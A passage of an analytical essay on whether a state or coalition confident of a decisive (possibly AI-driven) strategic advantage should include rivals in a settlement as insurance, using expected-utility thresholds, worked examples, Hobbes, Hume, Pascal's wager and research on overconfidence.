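# Inclusive settlements as insurance against overestimating one's own power

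## The choice between including and excluding others

A state, company or coalition that believes it is stronger than all its rivals can either exclude or include them. Under exclusion, this leader settles the future on its own terms and guarantees the others nothing. Under an inclusive settlement, it guarantees them a share of resources, a voice in decisions or protection from harm, even though it believes it could refuse. One argument for inclusion appeals only to the leader's self-interest. Leaders sometimes misjudge their strength, and a leader that has excluded everyone and then turns out to be weak is at the mercy of rivals who owe it nothing. If it offers a settlement and its strength is real, it loses only what it gave away.

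The relevant strength is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that such an advantage depends on the holder's surroundings. A technology that would have enabled its holder to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. An advantage is illusory when the leader believes in it but it is absent, unusable or too short-lived to rely on.

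Two actions and two states of the world give four outcomes:

| | The advantage is real | The advantage is illusory |
|---|---|---|
| Include | The leader dominates, minus what it promised to others | The leader is weaker than it thought, but has guarantees of its own if the others keep the bargain |
| Exclude | The leader takes everything | Stronger rivals decide, and they owe the leader nothing |

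Exclusion leads to both the best and the worst outcome for the leader. Inclusion helps a leader that proves weak only if the terms protect both sides. Handing territory to a rival without such terms makes the rival richer and gives the leader no claim on it. The leader does have a claim if both sides agree beforehand that each keeps at least a tenth, whoever proves stronger. The table assumes that the leader's choice does not affect whether its advantage is real. This is a simplification, because resources given to a rival could narrow a real lead, and shutting the rival out could push it to arm.

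### What an inclusive settlement is

A share of resources is a fixed fraction of the eventual total, while a guaranteed minimum is a fixed amount. In a hypothetical economy of 100 units, a one-tenth share and a minimum of 10 units are both worth 10 units. If the economy then grows a thousandfold, the share is worth 10,000 units and the minimum is still worth 10. A successful leader therefore gives up far less by guaranteeing a minimum, but a leader that ends up living on the minimum also gets far less from it.

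A voice in decisions means a vote, a seat or a right to be consulted, and on its own it can be weak protection. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that under majority rule the majority could ban things it does not much value and a minority values highly. A veto would let the minority block such a ban, but it can also let a single holdout stop something that everyone else needs. Protection from harm can also be given without transferring wealth or votes. For example, Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a policy under which the United States would decide not to threaten the survival of its adversaries, even if it gained AI systems that would make doing so easy.

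A leader need not be charitable to include others as insurance. A leader moved by charity or a moral duty to share would give just as much if it were certain of its strength, but the insurance argument gives a leader reason to concede only if it is uncertain. Inclusion also differs from appeasement, because a party that offers an inclusive settlement thinks it could refuse, while a party that appeases believes the other side is stronger, or at least able to hurt it now, and concedes to delay the harm.

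Patell and Guest answer the complaint that reassuring adversaries is an undue concession by saying that the motive for restraint is its benefit to the United States. A frightened rival might start a preventive war, and restraint lowers that risk even for a leader that has judged its own strength perfectly. This is not quite the insurance argument, which applies only if the leader might have misjudged its strength.

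### Expected utility and the language of insurance

Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 50 dollars. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to whoever is choosing, and it need not be proportional to money. Someone who needs 40 dollars for the last train home may well prefer a certain 40 dollars to the toss. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible results, again weighted by probability, and under the standard theory of rational choice, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility.

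The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 otherwise. So taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a dry walk without it, the order of the outcomes would be the same. But taking the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

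A leader likewise has to judge how far apart the outcomes are, as well as knowing that ruling alone is best and exclusion by stronger rivals is worst. Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter, because doubling every utility, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the recommendation.

The size of the gaps depends on what the leader wants resources for. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the richer a person is, the less each extra coin is worth to them. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a lottery ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, and a pauper cannot, although the expected value is 10,000 for both. Logarithmic utility is a common way to express this. Every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars in savings is as great an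 improvement as going from 10,000 to 20,000. With linear utility, each further unit is worth as much as the last. A donor who cares about the number of hungry people fed may think this way, since the ten-thousandth meal counts as much as the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that inclusion leaves the leader with 90 units of resources instead of 100 if its advantage is real, and 10 instead of 1 if it isn't. If value is linear in resources, the leader gives up 10 in the first case to gain 9 in the second. If value is the natural logarithm of resources, it gives up 0.105 to gain 2.303, about 22 times as much.

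It is not obvious which scale fits a given leader. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, used the logarithm as an illustration in a 2018 EA Global talk and said that people do not ordinarily regard utility as linear in resources. Forethought's essay adds that self-interested preferences usually level off quickly, while altruistic ones do so more slowly and sometimes not at all. But self-interested preferences can also be linear. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want galaxies as collector's items.

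The other terms come from insurance. A household might pay a premium of 300 dollars a year for fire insurance and get nothing back in most years. The cover is the amount the insurer promises, perhaps 200,000 dollars to rebuild the house. The payout is the money the household receives after a fire, which may be nothing if the insurer is bankrupt. For the leader, the premium (c) is the utility it gives up by including others when its advantage is real. Its cover is the protection (g), the utility it gains from having included them when its advantage is illusory and they keep the bargain. Payout reliability (r) is the probability that they keep the bargain once they turn out to be stronger. Doubt (q) is the probability that the advantage is illusory. Inclusion has the higher expected utility when q is above c / (c + r × g).

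The analogy with home insurance has an important limit, because the leader must rely on the rival itself to honor the settlement, just when the rival has become strong enough to refuse. A home insurer is a third party that a court can force to pay.

### How an advantage can be illusory

A rival may be stronger than it looks because it hides what it has built or stolen. The leader's own systems may fail when an enemy attacks them, even if they did well in tests. The leader may fail to turn a technical lead into wealth, influence or military force. And a real lead may shrink as rivals copy, invest and spy.

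*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses the failure to turn capability into power. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks, exists or is imminent, and considers what would follow for the United States and China. According to the report, building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a reasonable cost compared with other options, and sometimes converting AGI into power "could prove unworkable".

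CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, downstream political effects, and large-scale misalignment or loss of control. Because of the last, winning the race could leave a country weaker. CNAS also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A leader should expect its rivals to receive similar advice, which could shorten its lead. CNAS describes its analysis as informed speculation, and little more seems possible at this stage, though there is some historical evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI advances are rather unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

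In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler gives several reasons to doubt that a leader can find out how strong it is before it chooses. Experts disagree even about what present AI systems can do. Research runs along many lines, some of them secret, and new algorithms have undercut forecasts based on counting computer hardware. The automation of AI research speeds up progress and makes its direction harder to predict. A state also cannot be sure what its competitors know. In 2023, the discovery of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, revealed that intruders had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Secrecy within a government also keeps its own analysts from seeing everything their side knows or has missed. It is also uncertain whether future surveillance or analysis will resolve today's doubts or create new ones. Drexler concludes that no actor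 can now have high, justifiable confidence of winning an AI arms race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar view from the study of war. Unlike planes and missiles, AI is not easy to count, and present methods of assessing its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two states might therefore go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning, and if both put their chance above one half, at least one is mistaken.

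Drexler's case has limits. He allows that the gap between two sides could become so large that it was clear which had the advantage, which would reduce the doubt. (He thinks this would also be dangerous, because the side that saw itself losing might turn to extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones.) Uncertainty also means that a rival may be weaker than the leader fears. The essay contains no estimate of how likely a confident leader is to be wrong. It gives good reason to think that some doubt exists and may persist, which supports inclusion but isn't enough to establish the case for it.

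### Why AI raises the stakes

Leaders overestimated their own power long before computers existed. With AI, the advantage in dispute might be larger than earlier ones, arrive faster, and be harder to undo.

Some writers claim that sole possession of powerful AI could upset nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest report this claim but think it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. Their definition is demanding, since the holder must be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, which requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once.

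The case for speed rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build successively better AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) alongside similar claims, thought it plausible that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Rendall and colleagues accept that one state could gain a decisive advantage very quickly in this way, and that a world without a ruler could end up with one. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any such lead short-lived.

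RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a modelling study from an American research institute, examines whether a lead would last. Its simulations, run with widely varying assumptions, produced two patterns. In one, technology spreads, investment takes time to adjust, and the follower catches up. In the other, feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest early lead grows into extreme economic dominance. The second pattern does not require AI that improves itself, because deployment can generate data that improve the product, and profits can pay for infrastructure that the follower cannot match. A simulation cannot establish which pattern the real world will follow, and a leader in the early stages may not know either.

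All this raises the stakes in both columns of the table, because a lead that lasts indefinitely makes exclusion more tempting if the leader really has it and far worse if a rival turns out to have it instead. AI therefore makes a mistake in either direction more harmful, but does not by itself favour inclusion. The choice matters even if no such advantage exists. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, warn that expectations of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage could set off a dangerous all-out race. In RAND's simulations, a follower gains much more from acting while the gap is small than from trying to stop the leader later. Rivals therefore have reason to contest a lead early, when the leader has had the least time to learn whether it is real. Great powers could also still strike a deal in this period, before either knew who was ahead.

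## The argument and the doubt at which it begins to hold

A leader that cannot yet tell whether its lead is real has some doubt about its own strength. The case for acting on that doubt by including others rests on five premises:

1. The leader may be wrong about its power.
2. If it is wrong, exclusion is ruinous.
3. If it is right, inclusion is cheap.
4. Inclusion protects a leader that was wrong.
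5. Inclusion does not itself create the danger.

A leader is fallible if its probability of error is above zero. Ruin means a loss that inclusion could have prevented, so a leader gains nothing from an earlier bargain with rivals who would have left it a comfortable share after conquering it. The leader's sacrifice is measured in utility, so giving up even a tenth of everything may be a small sacrifice for a leader that keeps the rest.

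Even if a leader could be wrong about its power, would be ruined by defeat, and could include others by giving up little, it has no reason to include them if the winners would ignore their side of the bargain. Inclusion could also create the danger of defeat, since resources given to a rival might narrow a real lead. For now, suppose that the leader's doubt, q, is the same whether it includes or excludes others.

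### The break-even doubt

Let A be the utility of excluding others with a real advantage, and B the utility of excluding them with an illusory one. The expected utilities are then:

Exclusion: (1 − q) × A + q × B

Inclusion: (1 − q) × (A − c) + q × (B + r × g)

Protection enters as r × g because the leader gains g if the others keep the bargain and, on the simplest assumption, nothing if they break it. When we subtract the expected utility of exclusion from that of inclusion, A and B both cancel, leaving q × r × g − (1 − q) × c. Inclusion is better when this is positive, which happens when q is above the break-even doubt:

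q* = c / (c + r × g)

The same condition can be stated as odds. A leader that thinks itself 20 times as likely to be strong as weak should include others if the expected protection, r × g, is more than 20 times the premium. The premium is the difference in value between ruling alone and ruling with obligations, so the total value of victory does not appear in the formula.

As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 units of resources in total, and a leader that excludes others and loses keeps 1 unit. An inclusive settlement gives the weaker side 10% of the total, whichever side that turns out to be. Utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase in resources adds 1 to utility.

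| | The advantage is real | The advantage is illusory |
|---|---|---|
| Include | 9,000 units, utility 3.954 | 1,000 units if the others keep the bargain, utility 3 |
| Exclude | 10,000 units, utility 4 | 1 unit, utility 0 |

The premium is 4 − 3.954, or 0.046, and the protection is 3. If the others are certain to keep the bargain, the break-even doubt is 0.046 / 3.046, about 1.5%. A leader that is 98% sure of its superiority should therefore include them.

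The threshold rises as the others become less reliable:

| Payout reliability (r) | Break-even doubt (q*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 60% |

If victors keep such promises one time in ten, a leader could be 90% sure of its strength and still be right to exclude others. If they keep them one time in a hundred, it should include others only if it thinks it is more likely weak than strong, and then it is hardly a leader in the sense meant here. Evidence about whether victors keep their promises therefore matters as much as evidence about the leader's own strength.

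The result also depends on how bad defeat is. If a defeated excluder kept 100 units instead of 1, the protection would fall from 3 to 1 and the threshold would rise to 4.4%, still with perfect reliability. If it kept 1,000, there would be nothing to insure. (Under linear values, the original shares put the threshold at about 50%.)

A stylised payoff table for two great powers in Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* leads to a similar figure. It gives each side +95 for mutual cooperation, +100 for winning a contest for domination and −100 for losing one. Winning is worth only 5 more than cooperating, because Drexler expects advanced AI to make both sides rich, while losing is 195 worse. With perfect reliability, the break-even doubt is therefore 5 / 200, or 2.5%. Drexler does not draw this figure himself, and he concedes that a gap of 5, based on material welfare, may undervalue the satisfaction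 of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred soil. A leader who cared a great deal about such things would have a higher break-even doubt.

### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's powerless creatures

Thomas Hobbes gave an early form of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he answers a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so brings a benefit, especially one that would free a man from having to care about "the power of other men". The Foole's example is seizing a kingdom.

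Hobbes replies that if everything a person could foresee pointed to his own destruction, his act was unreasonable even if unforeseeable luck saved him. He adds that in a condition of war nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit without allies. Someone who openly says it is reasonable to cheat his allies can stay among them only while they fail to see the danger, and he cannot sensibly rely on their mistakes. In the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains that strength alone is not enough because the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining others in the same danger. He argues that even a successful rebel acted against reason, because he could not have expected to win and because his victory taught others to depose him in the same way.

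Hobbes thus judges a gamble by what the gambler could know beforehand, and the insurance argument depends on the same rule. He uses it to condemn acts that could be expected to end badly, but with probabilities the rule also counts against some acts that would usually succeed. At a doubt of 5%, exclusion would succeed 19 times in 20 for the leader in the worked example and still have the lower expected utility. The success of many bold leaders is therefore weak evidence that they chose well.

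Hobbes comes closer to opposing the premise about protection, though. His reply to the Foole concerns covenants that the other side has already performed or that some power can enforce. Where no common power exists, as between sovereign states, he holds that mutual promises are void as long as either side has reason to fear that the other will not keep its promise. A leader that turned out to be weak would be relying on a promise of this kind.

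David Hume considered the opposite extreme a century later. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment, however much we provoke them. He thinks humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would hold their possessions only by our permission. Hume derives the obligations of justice from their usefulness to society, and in this case we would never suffer for ignoring those obligations.

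If a leader's rivals are like these creatures, q is zero and the formula gives the same answer as Hume. If including them carries any premium, the leader has no self-interested reason to do so, though it may have other reasons. In *Hume's Theory of Justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Robert Sugden defends this reading of Hume against Peter Vanderschraaf, who objected that such theories deny the benefits of justice to people who cannot contribute to the cooperative surplus. Sugden answers that a practice of helping the vulnerable creates obligations of humanity, though not of justice.

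So the dispute between Hobbes and Hume is largely about the factual question of whether anyone is ever that much stronger than everyone else and can know it. Hume's own examples suggest caution. He thinks the description plainly fits our relation to animals. But he writes that the great superiority of Europeans over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" ourselves in the same position towards them, and to throw off justice and even humanity. He also observes that men, when united, have the bodily force to keep women in subjection everywhere, yet women are commonly able to break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. Here the stronger side cannot use its advantage because its coalition does not stay together. The colonial case supports the insurance argument less well. The Europeans may have overestimated their superiority, but most of those who acted on that belief were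 never at the mercy of the people they had dispossessed.

### The argument in reverse

A critic can use the same form of argument to defend exclusion. The leader may be wrong about its rivals' goodwill, in which case including them is ruinous because it gives them the means to overthrow the leader. If they are friendly, the leader loses little by excluding them, since a leader that really is dominant can manage without them. Exclusion would then be insurance against overestimating rivals' goodwill, just as inclusion is insurance against overestimating one's own power. Drexler's table is also consistent with this reply, since a power that cooperates while the other seeks domination gets the same −100 as one that fights and loses.

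Blaise Pascal's wager is the best-known argument of this kind. Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. In the version that most critics discuss, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, someone who wagers for God gains infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so wagering for God has the higher expected utility whether the probability that God exists is one half or one in a billion, and nobody needs to estimate it.

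The same feature makes the wager easy to reverse. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" from Martin (1983), a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. If that reward is also infinite and the god has any positive probability, wagering against God has infinite expected utility too, and the two calculations give no reason to prefer either choice. This is one form of the "many gods" objection. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* reports that perhaps the most common view is that the objection is decisive. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a similar answer to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. This "many muggers" answer is that the stranger's offer is not the only remote chance of something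 wonderful.

With finite stakes, the reversed argument does not cancel the insurance argument, and the leader has to estimate both dangers and compare them. A leader could dismiss the insurance argument by reversing it if there were only a remote possibility of disaster on each side and no evidence about either. In the worked example, however, the stakes are finite and the threshold is 1.5%, about the probability of drawing one named card from a pack. Prudent people ordinarily act on chances of that size, and they don't treat all possible dangers as equal. William Chillingworth, an English theologian quoted in James Franklin's *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, observed in the 1630s that people forgo things they badly want out of "a probable fear" of later danger, and take great trouble for gains that are finite and only probable.

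To make the comparison, drop the assumption that inclusion leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose inclusion raises the probability that the leader ends up weaker than its rivals from q to q + d. Inclusion is then better if

(q + d) × r × g > (1 − q − d) × c + d × (A − B)

The last term is the loss from turning victories into defeats, and in the worked example A − B is 4. If a leader has a doubt of 5% and its rivals are certain to keep the bargain, inclusion could raise the danger of losing power by as much as 11 percentage points, to 16%, before exclusion became the better choice. The leader can accept this increase because it would still have 1,000 units after losing power to rivals who keep their promises. If the rivals would keep the bargain only half the time, the same leader could accept a rise of at most 1.3 points. If they would keep it one time in ten, inclusion would be the worse choice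 even if it didn't raise the danger at all.

The critic's case is therefore strongest when rivals are unreliable, because such rivals could use what the leader gives them to do harm and would provide little insurance. But the critic still needs to show that a particular concession would raise the danger by more than the leader can accept, and a general suspicion of rivals does not show this. A promised income, for instance, should raise the danger less than a shared weapons laboratory would. The value of d could even be negative, since a rival with a guaranteed future has less reason to arm. The form of the two arguments does not settle these estimates.

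### Why the overconfident decline cover

All of this supposes that the leader uses the right value of q, and the leaders who most need insurance are the least likely to do so. Suppose a leader feels a doubt of 0.5%, while leaders who are this confident on similar evidence in fact turn out to be wrong 10% of the time. Under the worked example with perfect reliability, the leader compares 0.5% with 1.5% and declines to include anyone. By its own estimate, inclusion would lower its expected utility by 0.03. At the true error rate it would raise it by 0.26. The leader has applied the formula correctly and reached the wrong answer. (With a reliability of 0.1 it would be right to decline, since even 10% is below the threshold of 13%, but only by luck.)

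A gap of this size is quite believable. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials, most of them students at advanced military colleges, judged the chances that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Almost all of them (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain of every judgment.

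These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and a government deciding the future of the world would presumably think more carefully. Careful analysis can remove overconfidence or even reverse it. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes that examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the analysts underconfident. But he also cites work showing that groups of like-minded people can end up with more extreme views than their members started with. A quarter is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probability that a confident leader is wrong about its power. Still, the survey makes it hard to accept a felt doubt of 0.5% at face value, particularly from a small circle of people who already agree.

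People who underestimate their risks also tend to buy too little cover. Sandroni and Squintani (2004), in *A Survey on Overconfidence, Insurance and Self-Assessment Training Programs*, describe a British survey of about 1,000 employed people in which those who thought their jobs were at risk were more likely to want unemployment insurance than those who felt secure. Experience does not reliably correct overconfidence. Taxi drivers in Sydney remained too optimistic about their ability to drive safely when tired, although fatigue was correlated with accidents among them. Lack of money can also keep people uninsured, and Sandroni and Squintani found signs of this among some motorists. According to Daniel Schwarcz's *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets*, consumers tend to show either surprisingly little interest in cover against catastrophes or "bizarre enthusiasm" for it.

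Overconfident buyers can make insurance worse for low-risk buyers too. *Overconfidence, Insurance and Paternalism* (Sandroni and Squintani, 2007) models an insurance market with three types of buyer. Some have a low risk of accident and know it, some have a high risk and know it, and some have a high risk but believe it is low. Insurers cannot observe anyone's risk or beliefs. Overconfident buyers choose the same contract as low-risk buyers because they hold the same beliefs about their risk, and competition sets the price according to the two groups' average risk. The price rises with the proportion of overconfident buyers. Past a certain point, both groups think the insurance is too expensive and buy none.

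The parallel with a leader is imperfect, since a settlement has no competitive market behind it. But here too, an overconfident leader and a truly dominant one hold the same beliefs and so make the same choice. An argument that appeals to those beliefs will persuade both or neither. In the model, once the overconfident are numerous enough, compulsory insurance makes low-risk buyers worse off because they subsidise everyone else. A rule that obliged every confident leader to include its rivals would similarly leave the truly dominant ones somewhat worse off. A defender of the rule can tell such a leader that inclusion was a sensible precaution given what it knew, but not that it gained by it.

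One remedy is for the leader to take an outside view of its superiority rather than rely on how doubtful it feels. It looks at past leaders whose cases seemed equally strong, counts how often they were wrong, and only then adjusts for what is special about its own situation. The hard step is choosing which past cases to count, because a decisive advantage from AI has no precedent and a leader that wants to exclude others will be tempted to count only conquests that succeeded.

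Even a rough outside view can change the estimate substantially. If two rivals are each 99.5% sure of dominating the other, at least one of them is wrong, so the error rate between them is at least one half. A leader that discovers such a rival, and has no reason to trust its own analysts more than the rival's, should not keep its doubt at 0.5%. It can also allow for flaws in its analysis. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysis is unsound and that, if it is, the advantage is as likely to be illusory as real. The leader's doubt is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.5%, well above the baseline threshold even though the leader still thinks its analysis is probably right.

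The wording of the question also affects the answer. Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its logical opposite, and the average probabilities for the two added up to 110% instead of 100%. An adviser asked only whether the leader's advantage is decisive will probably lean towards yes. So will one asked only whether the rivals would betray a settlement, and that answer favours the reversed argument. It is better to ask about each possibility and its opposite, and to make the two probabilities add up to 100%.

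Such corrections need not take much time or money. Friedman showed a random group of officials information on how overconfident earlier participants had been. They took two minutes on average to read it, and their judgments improved significantly, almost entirely because they became more cautious. He could not test whether the effect lasts. In the Sandroni and Squintani model, voluntary training in self-assessment can also leave both low-risk and overconfident buyers better off without harming anyone, provided it is cheap and works often enough. None of the buyers who sign up expects to learn anything, but they join because graduates pay lower prices. A confident leader might likewise agree to an outside review of its estimates if its allies offered something in return, even if it expected the review to confirm its beliefs.

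The other remedy is to commit before any lead appears. Suppose two equal rivals agree in advance that the weaker will receive 10%. Using the figures from the worked example and assuming perfect reliability, each has an even chance of being the weaker, so the agreement has an expected utility of (3.954 + 3) / 2, or 3.48, for each, compared with 2 if the winner takes everything. Neither has to admit to any particular weakness. Even if both sides are 90% sure that they will come out ahead, each should sign, because a 10% doubt is far above the 1.5% at which the agreement becomes worthwhile.

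Hobbes recommends terms of this kind. His tenth law of nature forbids anyone entering into peace to reserve a right that he would not be content for all the others to have. His ninth requires everyone to acknowledge others as equals. His reason for it holds even if people are in fact unequal, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. The side that later proves dominant does lose by committing early, since it could have had everything. The commitment also has to hold once that side is sure of its strength and wants to be released. Mortgage lenders deal with a similar problem by requiring every borrower to keep the house insured until the loan ends, however safe the borrower feels. Two great powers have no lender above them, so they would need some other way to penalize leaving the agreement, and would have to arrange it while both still wanted the insurance.

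## What inclusion costs if the advantage is real

The premium of 0.046 in the worked example is based on the assumption that a strong leader gives up a tenth of its resources and nothing else. Whether the premium could be that low in a real settlement depends on what the parties want and on the powers they acquire along with their share. Drexler argues that advanced AI would make sharing less of a sacrifice because there would be so much more to share.

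### Drexler's thousandfold growth

Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler calls the outcomes he hopes for "Paretotopian", meaning that almost everyone would be far better off than today. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) begins with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. Then the stock grows by half. Both can now gain, but if either takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up poorer than it began. Finally the stock grows a thousandfold, and even a party left with a tenth is much richer than before.

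Drexler draws these steps as diagrams on a logarithmic scale. With base-10 logarithms and an equal start, the changes in utility work out as follows:

| Growth in total resources | Ending with 50% | Ending with 90% | Ending with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.26 | −0.70 |
| By half | +0.18 | +0.43 | −0.52 |
| Thousandfold | +3.00 | +3.26 | +2.30 |

If resources grow a thousandfold, a party that takes half the total gains 3.0, and a greedy party that takes 90% gains only 0.26 more. That extra is about 8% of the greedy party's total gain, compared with 59% when resources grow by half.

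The growth has to come soon enough to count in a single decision. World output has typically grown by about 3.5% a year. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, which is too far off for anyone to bargain over today. Drexler thinks AI could bring such an increase soon enough for decision-makers to weigh all of it at once.

Finally, he argues that greed provokes opposition. If a party would lose its whole gain by trying and failing to grab 90%, settling for half is better once the chance of failure exceeds about 8%. When resources grow only by half, the party could accept a 59% chance of failure.

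The table also shows a weakness in the argument. The difference between 50% and 90% is 0.26 in every row, including the one without growth. Differences on a logarithmic scale depend only on ratios, and 90% of any total is 1.8 times 50% of it. Growth makes the premium small relative to the whole gain but doesn't change its size.

Drexler concedes this in a footnote to an essay that shares the talk's title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend who might get $200,000, and then the same person choosing between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives both differences the same value, yet most people would be much more eager to double what they have now. Drexler concludes that the value of a difference depends on a person's situation when they judge it.

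Extra money may really matter less to someone with 100 million dollars, in which case the value of extra wealth falls faster than logarithmic utility implies, and growth does shrink the premium. Or the difference between two fortunes may only look small from a distance, and a leader that agreed to share would regret it once it was rich. The leader gives up little by including others only in the first case. To illustrate that case, suppose x units are worth x / (1 + x), which rises towards 1 and never reaches it. Having 90% rather than half is then worth 0.14 more when there is one unit to divide, and 0.0009 more when there are 1,000.

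The risk of conflict cannot make the premium small in the same way, because opposition cannot take away the gains of a leader whose advantage is real. The doubt q already covers the case where the advantage is not real. Growth does help the insurance argument, because it raises the protection. Suppose a defeated excluder keeps one unit however large the total becomes, while a guaranteed tenth grows with the total. If the total in the worked example rises from 10,000 units to 10 million, the premium stays at 0.046, but the protection doubles from 3 to 6 and the break-even doubt falls from 1.5% to about 0.8%.

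Drexler notes that some desires are easy to satisfy and that many people can use the same information at once, but Forethought offers some evidence that a leader's wants may be hard to satisfy. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Forethought takes this as a weak sign that much greater wealth would not make people much more altruistic, and adds that more advanced technology would give people more ways to spend money on themselves. A leader with linear values would never consider a tenth of the total trivial, however rich they became.

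The leader can also avoid the problem by promising a fixed amount. On the logarithmic scale, it loses 0.046 by giving up 10 units out of 100, but only 0.00004 by giving up 10 out of 100,000. Growth therefore makes inclusion a small sacrifice even if the leader's wants never level off, but only if the rival is content with the 10 units. Forethought points out that a party may be easier to satisfy while it is still poor, because it may get most of what it wants from goods whose value soon levels off. Once it is very rich, it may want more of the goods whose value does not.

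### When rivals want different things

A concession can help the rival more than it hurts the leader. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build an AI that would let the winner impose its values on the future. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, and to keep some of every species. If the ecologists thought this about 60% as good as victory, both sides would get 60 for certain.

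Tomasik also works through a case in which one side has an 80% chance of winning. He applies the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The stronger side ends up with about 88 points and the weaker with about 34. If the stronger side would have won, it has given up 12 points to give its rival 34. The first concessions on the same curve require even less sacrifice, since the stronger side can give the weaker one 10 points by giving up 1. Tomasik chose the curve for illustration, so these figures show only how small the sacrifice can be when each side ranks its wants differently.

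In a more extreme example from Forethought, most people want a pleasant, recognisably human world, and a small group wants the greatest possible total of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Sometimes one use of resources can serve both sides. If one party values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could build a society whose members have both.

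A leader may have to give up more to satisfy rivals who resemble it. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, so no single act pleases both. Either could strike a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Great powers that want the same territory or leading role face a similar problem.

Tomasik describes parties for whom compromise is a bad deal. If a party values resources in proportion to the square of their quantity, as someone who wants to build one enormous mind might, giving up a tenth of them loses 19% of their value. He thinks such parties are rare. Sacred values are more common, and people who hold them often become less willing to compromise when offered money. They are more willing to trade one sacred thing for another. A rival may therefore refuse income in place of a holy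 city, even if income is the easiest offer for the leader to make.

### What makes inclusion dear

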